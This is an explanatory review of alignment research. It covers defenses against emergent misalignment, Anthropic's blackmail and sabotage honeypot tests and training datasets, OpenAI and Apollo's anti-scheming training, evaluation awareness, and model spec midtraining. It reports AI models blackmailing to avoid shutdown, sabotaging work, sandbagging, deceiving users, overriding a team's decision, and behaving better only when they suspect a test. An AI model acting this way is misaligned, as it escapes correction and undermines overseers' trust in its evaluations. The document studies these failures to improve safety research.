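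In the other experiment, a small instruction-tuned Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model improved at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection had the best combination of scores, and the KL penalty and representation constraint also did well. Gradient projection had no obvious strength setting, so it appears as a single point and might not be best at other levels of capability loss. The error bars were wide even with six training runs per method, so the ranking is uncertain.

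Only the KL penalty was among the leading methods in both experiments. Safe LoRA did poorly in both, and Azarbal and colleagues left O-LoRA off the plots because of its poor results.

A reader of the post was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixed data, since both use the same examples. The researchers replied that the example answers came from elsewhere, so mixed training taught the model the style of that dataset, while the KL penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. They added that some of the preferred answers were only better than the rejected ones, not especially aligned, so poor data would partly explain why mixed training failed.

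Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) support that reading in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They selected alignment examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and they removed refusals. The table shows their results after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful medical advice. Both arms that mixed in extra data added 5%.

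| Arm | Misaligned general answers (%) | Harmful medical answers, as trained (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.8 | 51.7 | 11.2 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Random mixed data | 4.4 | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| Selected mixed data | 1.5 | 52.4 | 10.6 |

Selected data did better than the KL penalty on alignment and task learning, but the KL penalty produced far fewer incoherent answers, so neither method is better on all three measures. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 1.5% and 1.6% is not meaningful.

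The KL penalty also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. The model scored at most 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary SFT. The penalty did not make the model worse at learning to answer questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the task data, which directly penalizes changes to the model's answers on the task. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to the alignment data, so their version may not have the same weakness.

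Both studies measure general alignment with a short list of open-ended questions, which could miss bad behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes evidence that mixing benign data into harmful training data can leave a model misaligned only in such contexts. A method could then have an excellent trade-off curve because the questions didn't trigger the bad behaviour it failed to prevent.

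## Anthropic's comparison of training datasets on blackmail and sabotage tests

A narrow test is even less informative when the training examples resemble it, because a model can learn to handle those situations without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when it compared datasets meant to stop Claude from blackmailing or sabotaging people in simulated workplaces.

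### The agentic misalignment test

Aengus Lynch and other researchers built the original test, which Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will shut Alex down at 5 p.m. that day. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown. The researchers use the term agentic misalignment for cases like this, in which a model chooses to cause harm without being asked, to protect itself or its goal.

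The researchers varied two possible motives. One was the threat of replacement, and the other was a conflict between the model's instructions to serve American interests and the company's move towards a global outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed Kyle in 79 of 100 runs with both motives present, and in 25 with only the threat. The larger Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 runs with both and 86 with only the threat. With neither motive, none of the 16 models tested blackmailed anyone, so the motives triggered the behaviour.

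These rates don't measure how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately ruled out honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board couldn't be reached. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have led the model to use both, as a story would. They refined the prompts against Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 until those models misbehaved more, so comparisons with other models are uneven.

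The exercise was partly meant to be vivid. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that it should give policymakers something visceral, a remark the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. A scenario chosen for that reason is not obviously suited to comparing training methods, but the uneven tuning of the prompts matters much less when every arm starts from the same model.

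Anthropic later added two sets of scenarios, one in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and one in which it can frame a user for crimes. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they give the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

### The datasets and their results

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over the three families of honeypots. Sonnet 4 had already completed Anthropic's safety training, so the comparison measures what further SFT adds. It was pretrained before the blackmail test was published, so it could not have learned about the test from its pretraining data.

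Anthropic first trained the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, the model responded to them, and an AI judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not misbehaved. Training on these transcripts reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF was even less effective.

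The next datasets used the same honeypots with better answers. To generate these answers, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt (the text a model receives before a conversation), then removed them before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. The model still refused to misbehave, but it spent more of each answer weighing its ethical obligations. Training on these answers reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

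In the remaining dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses tiered responses and faster approval but declines to name a threshold.

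To write this "difficult advice" data, Claude drafted a scenario, revised the user's prompt, and answered it under instructions drawn from its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
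|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, the model's own answers, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written under added instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not revised | not stated | 2% |
| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | not stated | 19% |

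The figure of about 1% for the full advice dataset follows from the statement that rewriting the answers cut misalignment 19-fold, from 19%. The study's introduction reports zero instead. The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, so revising the prompts may have had no effect.

### What the better answers changed

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it describes. The drop from 15% to 3% supports them, because both arms used honeypots and in both the model refused the bait. (The models' hidden reasoning was switched off, so "reasons" here means the explanation in the visible answer.)

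A simpler explanation could account for part of the gap. The filtered answers came from the model itself, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Sonnet 4 misbehaved in only about 11% of a set of very similar honeypots. Training a model to imitate what it already usually does gives it little to learn. The added instructions produced answers that differed more from its usual ones, and any useful difference might have helped, whether or not it involved ethical reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment with answers that differ just as much from the model's usual ones but give no ethical reasons.

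Without the final rewriting, the advice answers still came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, yet training on them left misalignment at 19%. In the honeypot arm, added instructions had been enough to bring it down to 3%. The wording of the instructions and the amount of data also differed, but data far from the test seems to need better answers than data close to it. Kutasov and colleagues describe no arm trained on honeypot answers rewritten against the constitution. Their 28-fold gain in efficiency (85 million tokens against 3 million) therefore compares rewritten advice with honeypot answers that were not rewritten this way, so the change of subject from honeypots to advice may account for only part of the gain.

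The datasets also differed in size, because each filter discards a different number of transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts and found similar results, though they don't give the figures. The number of examples is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the honeypot arms. This check doesn't equalise tokens, though, and answers that include an explanation are probably longer. We also can't learn much from it about the 3-million-token advice set. An advice transcript that they chose at random runs to somewhat over 1,000 tokens, and if that is typical, the whole set held fewer than 3,000 transcripts.

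### Training near the test and testing elsewhere

The study's central argument is that training a model on situations close to those in a test can hide a problem without solving it. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of both tested and untested situations. Training near the test might change these rates to 1% and 18%, while broader training might change them to 1% and 5%. Both models would get the same test score, but the first would misbehave more than three times as often in untested situations. After training near the test, the score is no longer a fair guide to the model's wider behaviour, because it reflects how well the model has learned one kind of situation.

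Checking for this requires a held-out test, whose scenarios differ in kind from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor simulates many kinds of situations with the model and the model's behaviour is scored automatically. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the study, states that training on prompts very similar to the evaluation did not improve performance on this assessment. The advice arm scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the 30-million-token and 85-million-token honeypot arms. Since all of these arms started from Claude Sonnet 4, this comparison is the best evidence for the argument.

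Results from finished models support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only commercial models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded test suite. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

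Outside researchers have found a similar gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 new workplace scenarios for *AM-Bench*, covering seven industries, and ran each one 25 times per model. In each scenario, an agent doing routine tasks comes across a threat, such as a plan to replace it or cut off its access to data, and an opportunity to respond improperly. Unlike the original blackmail test, these scenarios put no time pressure on the model. Sonnet 4.5, which had almost no failures on Anthropic's suite, misbehaved in 7.0% of the 875 runs, or about 60. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, misbehaved in 0.2%.

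However, the two Sonnet models differ in more than honeypot training, so the comparison can't identify the cause. According to the system card, Sonnet 4.5 did much better than its predecessors on every measure of harmful autonomous action in Anthropic's automated audits. Training on data similar to the test therefore did not prevent a broad improvement in that model, though other changes to its training may have caused the improvement.

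The advice data is also indirectly connected to the honeypots. The researchers began generating it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The data contained no honeypots, but the researchers tried many versions and used honeypot scores to choose among them, so the winning version's low score probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. The automated assessment is a better check for this dataset as well, although Anthropic designed both the assessment and the training data, and the two may share blind spots.

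It is still unclear whether training on data that resembles the test must generalise badly. The honeypot arms had less carefully prepared answers than the advice arm, which could explain some of their weaker results on the held-out assessment. Applying the same rewriting to both datasets, with equal numbers of tokens, would isolate the effect of how closely the training data resembles the test.

### When a test runs out of failures

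Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score of zero on the agentic misalignment test. When every model scores zero, a test has a floor effect, and researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is better or whether a new method helps.

A score of zero is also compatible with occasional failures. If a model misbehaves at a true rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

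(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, so an agent that met situations like those tested 100,000 times could misbehave about 1,000 times.

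Small differences between rates near zero take many trials to detect. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent trials per arm to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate by the usual standard, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested their own prompt, which asks a model to reason in the form of a story that names everyone affected, follows the consequences and admits uncertainty. They recreated the blackmail scenario and a related one about leaking company secrets, and ran four recent models on both, with and without the prompt. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action, so they concluded, as they had planned for this outcome, that the experiment could not measure the prompt's effect. They suspect that developers' training now covers these well-known scenarios.

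Those 48 runs are even weaker evidence about any single condition, because each combination of model, scenario and prompt had only three runs. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63%. In the blackmail scenario, all 12 answers written with the new prompt also reached the length limit before the model stated its final decision, though by then its reasoning was rejecting blackmail.

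Running the same scenarios more times solves only part of the problem, because the formula assumes independent trials. Thousands of variations on one story can show that a model reliably handles that story, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a different one. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic described its suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. It withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic now dates the perfect record from Haiku 4.5, so the record begins with a result that Anthropic did not trust when it released the model.

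In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other ways in which recent models go wrong. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment, but its team has decided to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, though both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models, and that they had adjusted the scenario against some of them, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, models with no recorded blackmail still overrode the people in charge in this scenario.

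### Documents before post-training

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which used ordinary chats without the tools agents can use. They suggest that the model treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. This explanation fits the finding that Sonnet 4 behaved better in one sabotage scenario when the prompt called it Claude than when it had another name.

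If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, changing that background should help. To test this, Anthropic used midtraining, which trains the model on documents between pretraining and post-training. Anthropic calls it synthetic document fine-tuning, and related work develops it as model spec midtraining. These experiments started from a base model rather than from finished Sonnet 4. In one arm, Anthropic trained the model on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on a general set of chat transcripts. The reference arm used only the transcripts. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

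Rates kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. However, the reference model was trained on no extra documents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of additional training. Training another model on the same amount of neutral text would separate the two. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

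### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

To test whether improvements from early post-training last through later training, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model, then trained each with reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour.

| Starting point | Constitution documents | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General chat and agent tasks, mostly harmless |
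| Documents only | Yes | Same as the baseline |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality answers about avoiding harm |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values |

The versions that began better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well. The cleanest comparison is between the baseline and the documents-only version, since the documents are the only planned difference.

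Kutasov and colleagues make the stronger claim that the documents and high-quality answers interact positively with reinforcement learning. That is harder to establish from these four versions, because an interaction would make the lead grow, and a lead that merely persists shows only that the two improvements add up. No version had the high-quality answers without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether those answers need the documents to work.

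The choice of environments also limits the result, because they reward harmless behaviour, which training on the documents also promotes. Much of the reinforcement learning that commercial models receive rewards success at tasks such as coding, and this could erode the gains. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

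A separate experiment varied the reinforcement learning, starting from Sonnet 4's base model after some initial SFT. The researchers took simple chat environments, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model did not need. Honeypot scores improved faster when some of the training used these modified environments. The researchers call the effect substantial in the study's introduction, but describe it as "small but significant" in the results section.

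### Capability and other base models

Kutasov and colleagues test how well their models know the constitution, but they report no scores for general capabilities such as mathematics, coding or ordinary agent work. Each dataset's alignment tax, the capability lost through alignment training, is therefore unknown.

A model can pass a honeypot test by doing nothing, just as it can pass a refusal test by refusing everything. The training answers could encourage a milder form of this passivity, since they often praise human judgement and hand decisions back to people. Tests of ordinary agent work could reveal it. Capability scores might also change the ranking of the datasets. The advice set and the largest honeypot set both reduced misalignment to about 1%, but the honeypot set used 28 times as many tokens, and the two could have harmed other skills by very different amounts. Anthropic has used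 these methods in every commercial model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it presumably finds any loss of capability acceptable, but those models also received a great deal of other training.

The study doesn't show how the results, including the order of the datasets, depend on model size, because the main dataset comparison used Sonnet 4 and the four starting points came from a Haiku-class model. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they "don't have systematic evidence about how these methods scale", and that the techniques may need changes as models become more capable. They also warn that other organisations' base models may respond differently, and that details of Anthropic's training system may matter in ways they have not documented.

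## Anti-scheming training in o3 and o4-mini, and models that recognise tests

Simulated scenarios such as Anthropic's blackmail test can also mislead because a model may behave well only when it recognises the scenario as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It complicated a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two OpenAI reasoning models not to scheme. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal.

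### Covert actions and the anti-scheming rules

Hidden goals are hard to observe, so the researchers measured covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Examples in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) include lying, sabotaging useful work, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The scenarios never told a model to act covertly, but they made covert actions useful for reaching a goal. In one, o3 learned that being caught sandbagging would prevent its deployment, then had to grade a record of itself sandbagging.

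The researchers used deliberative alignment to train both models to reason about a written policy against scheming. Its main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The model should treat instructions or other pressures that conflict with this rule as violations of a more basic policy. It should report violations, assume a doubtful action is a violation, and refuse and alert a human if it cannot satisfy all the rules. It should also share its reasoning and make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or the greater good.

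The training environments covered a narrow kind of covert behaviour, in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules. The 26 test evaluations covered other failures, such as sabotage and sandbagging, across more than 180 environments, in settings from software engineering to game-theoretic problems. Different researchers built these evaluations independently, using different methods.

| Share of test samples | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
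|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models after training. This before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra practice. Training the same models in the same environments without the rules would show how much the rules add.

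A few serious failures remained. Sometimes a model acted covertly, either without considering the rules or despite having considered them. Very rarely, it invented a principle or badly misrepresented an existing one.

Apollo Research also describes two stress tests on o4-mini. In one, the researchers first trained the model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. This also made the model more likely to act covertly in unrelated situations. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers probed further, they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. They had not tried to make the model resist the training, so the result is little evidence of how the training would affect a model that does resist.

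In the other test, the researchers followed anti-scheming training with more training in skills such as coding. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% before anti-scheming training, and the model treated the rules slightly more like suggestions.

Neither organisation's summary of the study includes capability scores, so the alignment tax is unknown. However, rules that favour refusal in doubtful cases could make a model less useful.

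### How awareness can lower a measured rate

If a model misbehaves less when it suspects a test, training that makes it suspicious more often will lower its measured misbehaviour, even if it behaves exactly as before when it believes a situation is real. Using the same base model does not remove this problem, because the change in suspicion happens during the training being evaluated.

In the following invented example, researchers test each arm 1,000 times and record whether the model suspects a test.

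| | Runs before training | Misbehaved | Runs after training | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | 800 | 160 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Suspects a test | 200 | 4 (2%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All runs | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) |

Measured misbehaviour falls by more than half, although neither of the two separate rates has changed. In ordinary use, if the model never suspected a test, both arms would misbehave 20% of the time. In general, the overall rate is

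r = a × m(suspects) + (1 − a) × m(does not suspect)

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test and each m is a misbehaviour rate. Training can lower r by changing how the model behaves or by raising a. To separate the two, researchers can recalculate the trained arm's overall rate using the original arm's value of a. Here that gives 16.4%, so the apparent improvement disappears.

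### Testing whether awareness caused the improvement

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour by editing o3's written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted it. This is better evidence than a correlation, which could arise because the most artificial scenarios also give the model the least incentive to act covertly.

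The edits show that awareness can suppress covert actions, but not how much of the thirtyfold drop it explains. Apollo Research says only that it may explain part. If both rows of the results table describe the same mix of tests, the published rates limit how much *stated* awareness can explain. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, stated awareness would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert-action rate fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points.

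The true contribution is probably much smaller. If the samples in which the models newly voiced suspicion were otherwise typical, and suspicion stopped all covert action, the increase in stated awareness would account for only about 0.3 points in o3 and 0.4 in o4-mini. Most of o3's improvement therefore came in samples where it wrote nothing about a test. It may have become more honest in those samples, or it may have recognised the tests without mentioning them.

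OpenAI also tested anti-scheming training on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. Deception, such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, about a 55% reduction, compared with a 97% reduction in the scheming tests. OpenAI suggests that awareness of being tested is one possible reason for the smaller improvement. But the two tests measure different behaviour by different methods, so the gap does not show how much awareness contributed.

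Other training can also raise a model's awareness of being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of o3's original training that used reinforcement learning to improve capability, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero. Two arms of an experiment could therefore differ in awareness simply because one had more reinforcement learning, so a good experiment would include an arm with the same amount of training on tasks unrelated to safety.

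### Why stated suspicion is an imperfect measure

Splitting the results by what a model writes works only if the model writes down its suspicions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. One scenario puts the model under pressure to falsify records of values that exceed a limit. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned better motives or stopped writing about oversight. Either way, a split by stated suspicion would put nearly all of the released model's runs in the "no suspicion" row.

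Even when a model writes that it suspects a test, the suspicion can be hard to find. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for sources of oversight, and the researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review.

Training can also bias the comparison by changing which runs contain suspicion. Suppose half of a test's scenarios are blatant, with a misbehaviour rate of 30%, and half are subtle, with a rate of 10%. Before training, no runs contain suspicion, and the overall rate is 20%. If training only teaches the model to recognise the blatant scenarios as tests, the runs without suspicion are now all subtle ones, and the rate among them is 10%. The measured rate has halved, although the model behaves no better in the scenarios it does not recognise as tests. Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers creates the same bias. Comparing the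 arms scenario by scenario reduces this bias if each scenario still has enough runs without suspicion.

A model's stated belief can also be a poor explanation of its action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

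Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested without waiting for the model to mention it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also tests whether models can tell test records from records of real use when asked. The result is an upper limit on awareness and doesn't measure how often awareness affects a decision.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activations. An Anthropic system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks), quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes suppressing one internal representation of being tested. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random interventions had much smaller effects. The test does not depend on what the model writes, but it covers only the representations that researchers have found.

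### How often frontier models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness has become much more common since the 2025 study. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one of the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. At that rate, only about 20 of 500 episodes would contain no stated suspicion, which is too few for a useful comparison with the rest. Even if none of those 20 contained a failure, the true failure rate could be nearly 14%.

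If a model doesn't mention being tested in its written reasoning, that is also becoming weaker evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The best earlier model tested could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably also infer that it is being tested without writing that down. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

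Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum author cheema, summarises the results. A grader judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. This figure and UK AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Cheema points out that the system card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Both are needed to correct a comparison between two arms.

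In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum author, peralice (2026), tried to measure directly how being told about a test changes models' behaviour. The small experiment added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Adding the line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The test covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

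Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent-safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose shifted its success rate in opposite directions. This may explain the large effect of peralice's added line, which mentioned both a test and its subject, agent behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) likewise cites research in which stated awareness had only a limited effect.

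XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI already disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved or because they recognised the evaluation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour within a test cannot show whether it has merely overfitted to the test's features or uses them strategically to behave differently elsewhere.

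More realistic tests would help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, simulates a new model's deployment using real conversations with identifying details removed. Giving every arm the same conversations would make it harder for any of them to recognise a test. The method is less useful for studying sabotage and other high-stakes misconduct, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the opportunity for it. UK AISI notes in its case study that test awareness may be unavoidable when testing for such misconduct, since a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would yet give it such a task in real use.

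## Midtraining on documents about good behaviour, tried on several base models

Kutasov and colleagues warned that other organisations' base models might respond differently to documents like those about Claude's constitution. In 2026, four research teams reported results from training other models on similar documents. The results ranged from a thirteenfold drop in misconduct to almost no effect outside the kind of question the documents covered.

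### Model spec midtraining

A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that example answers show a model what to do but not why, so it can draw the wrong lesson from good examples. They first train the model on AI-written documents that discuss the spec and its reasons, then fine-tune it on conversations that follow the spec.

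In one demonstration, two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B were trained on documents that explained a taste for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained it as a preference for affordable things, and the second's as a preference for American things. Both copies then had identical SFT on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since only the documents differed, they must have caused the difference in behaviour.

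The safety experiment used Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. Both were already instruction-tuned, so "midtraining" is a loose term here. The documents dealt with self-preservation. They covered how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means, and Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, so they differed in kind from the test scenarios, which were versions of the agentic misalignment test. However, the spec was written about self-preservation, the motive those scenarios appeal to.

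Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. The table gives the percentage of misaligned behaviour in both measurements.

| Arm | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, repeat | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
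| Documents, then the same SFT | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. On Qwen2.5, adding the documents removed more than 40 points of misalignment that SFT had left. On Qwen3, SFT had already removed most of the misalignment, and the documents removed another 7 points in the original measurement and about 3 in the repeat. A single figure for what the documents add would be misleading, because the effect differed this much between two models of the same size from the same developer.

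Li and colleagues also found that, on both models, documents followed by SFT without written reasoning beat SFT with written reasoning. This could matter to developers who avoid training directly on a model's reasoning so that it stays an accurate record for monitoring.

### What crossing two stages reveals

A crossed design tries every combination of two treatments. With documents and fine-tuning, that means four arms: neither, documents only, fine-tuning only, and both. The design shows what each stage does alone, and also whether the documents change what the model learns from fine-tuning. Statisticians call this an interaction. For a trait T that the training is meant to increase,

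interaction = [T(both) − T(fine-tuning only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the documents when fine-tuning follows, and the second is their benefit without it. If the two are equal, the effects of the two stages add. If the first is larger, the documents have made the fine-tuning more effective, as Li and colleagues' theory predicts.

On Qwen2.5, adding midtraining on the documents to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut misalignment by a further 43 percentage points. The documents therefore helped more with SFT than without it, unless they alone cut misalignment from 68% to 25% or lower. On Qwen3, adding the documents to SFT cut misalignment by only 7 more points, so there would be no such interaction if the documents alone cut it from 54% to 47%. Li and colleagues report that neither stage alone came close to the combination and call the two complementary.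 That is a fair description of the Qwen2.5 results, but on Qwen3, SFT alone achieved 40 of the combination's 47 points of improvement.

How two stages appear to interact also depends on the scale of measurement, especially near zero. Suppose the misconduct rate is 60% with neither stage, 30% with either one and 10% with both. Each stage alone removes 30 percentage points, so adding the effects predicts 0% with both, and 10% is worse than predicted. But each stage alone also halves the rate, so halving it twice predicts 15%, and 10% is better than predicted. Researchers who claim that two stages reinforce each other need to say which prediction their result beats.

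Baines and colleagues calculated the interaction for the cheese experiment on six models, in points out of 100.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Seven of the twelve 95% intervals exclude zero, one of them barely. Only Gemma and Granite show the interaction for both values, and Qwen shows it for neither. On OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the documents about American values made the model more pro-American without the cheese training than with it, which means that much of their effect there was direct.

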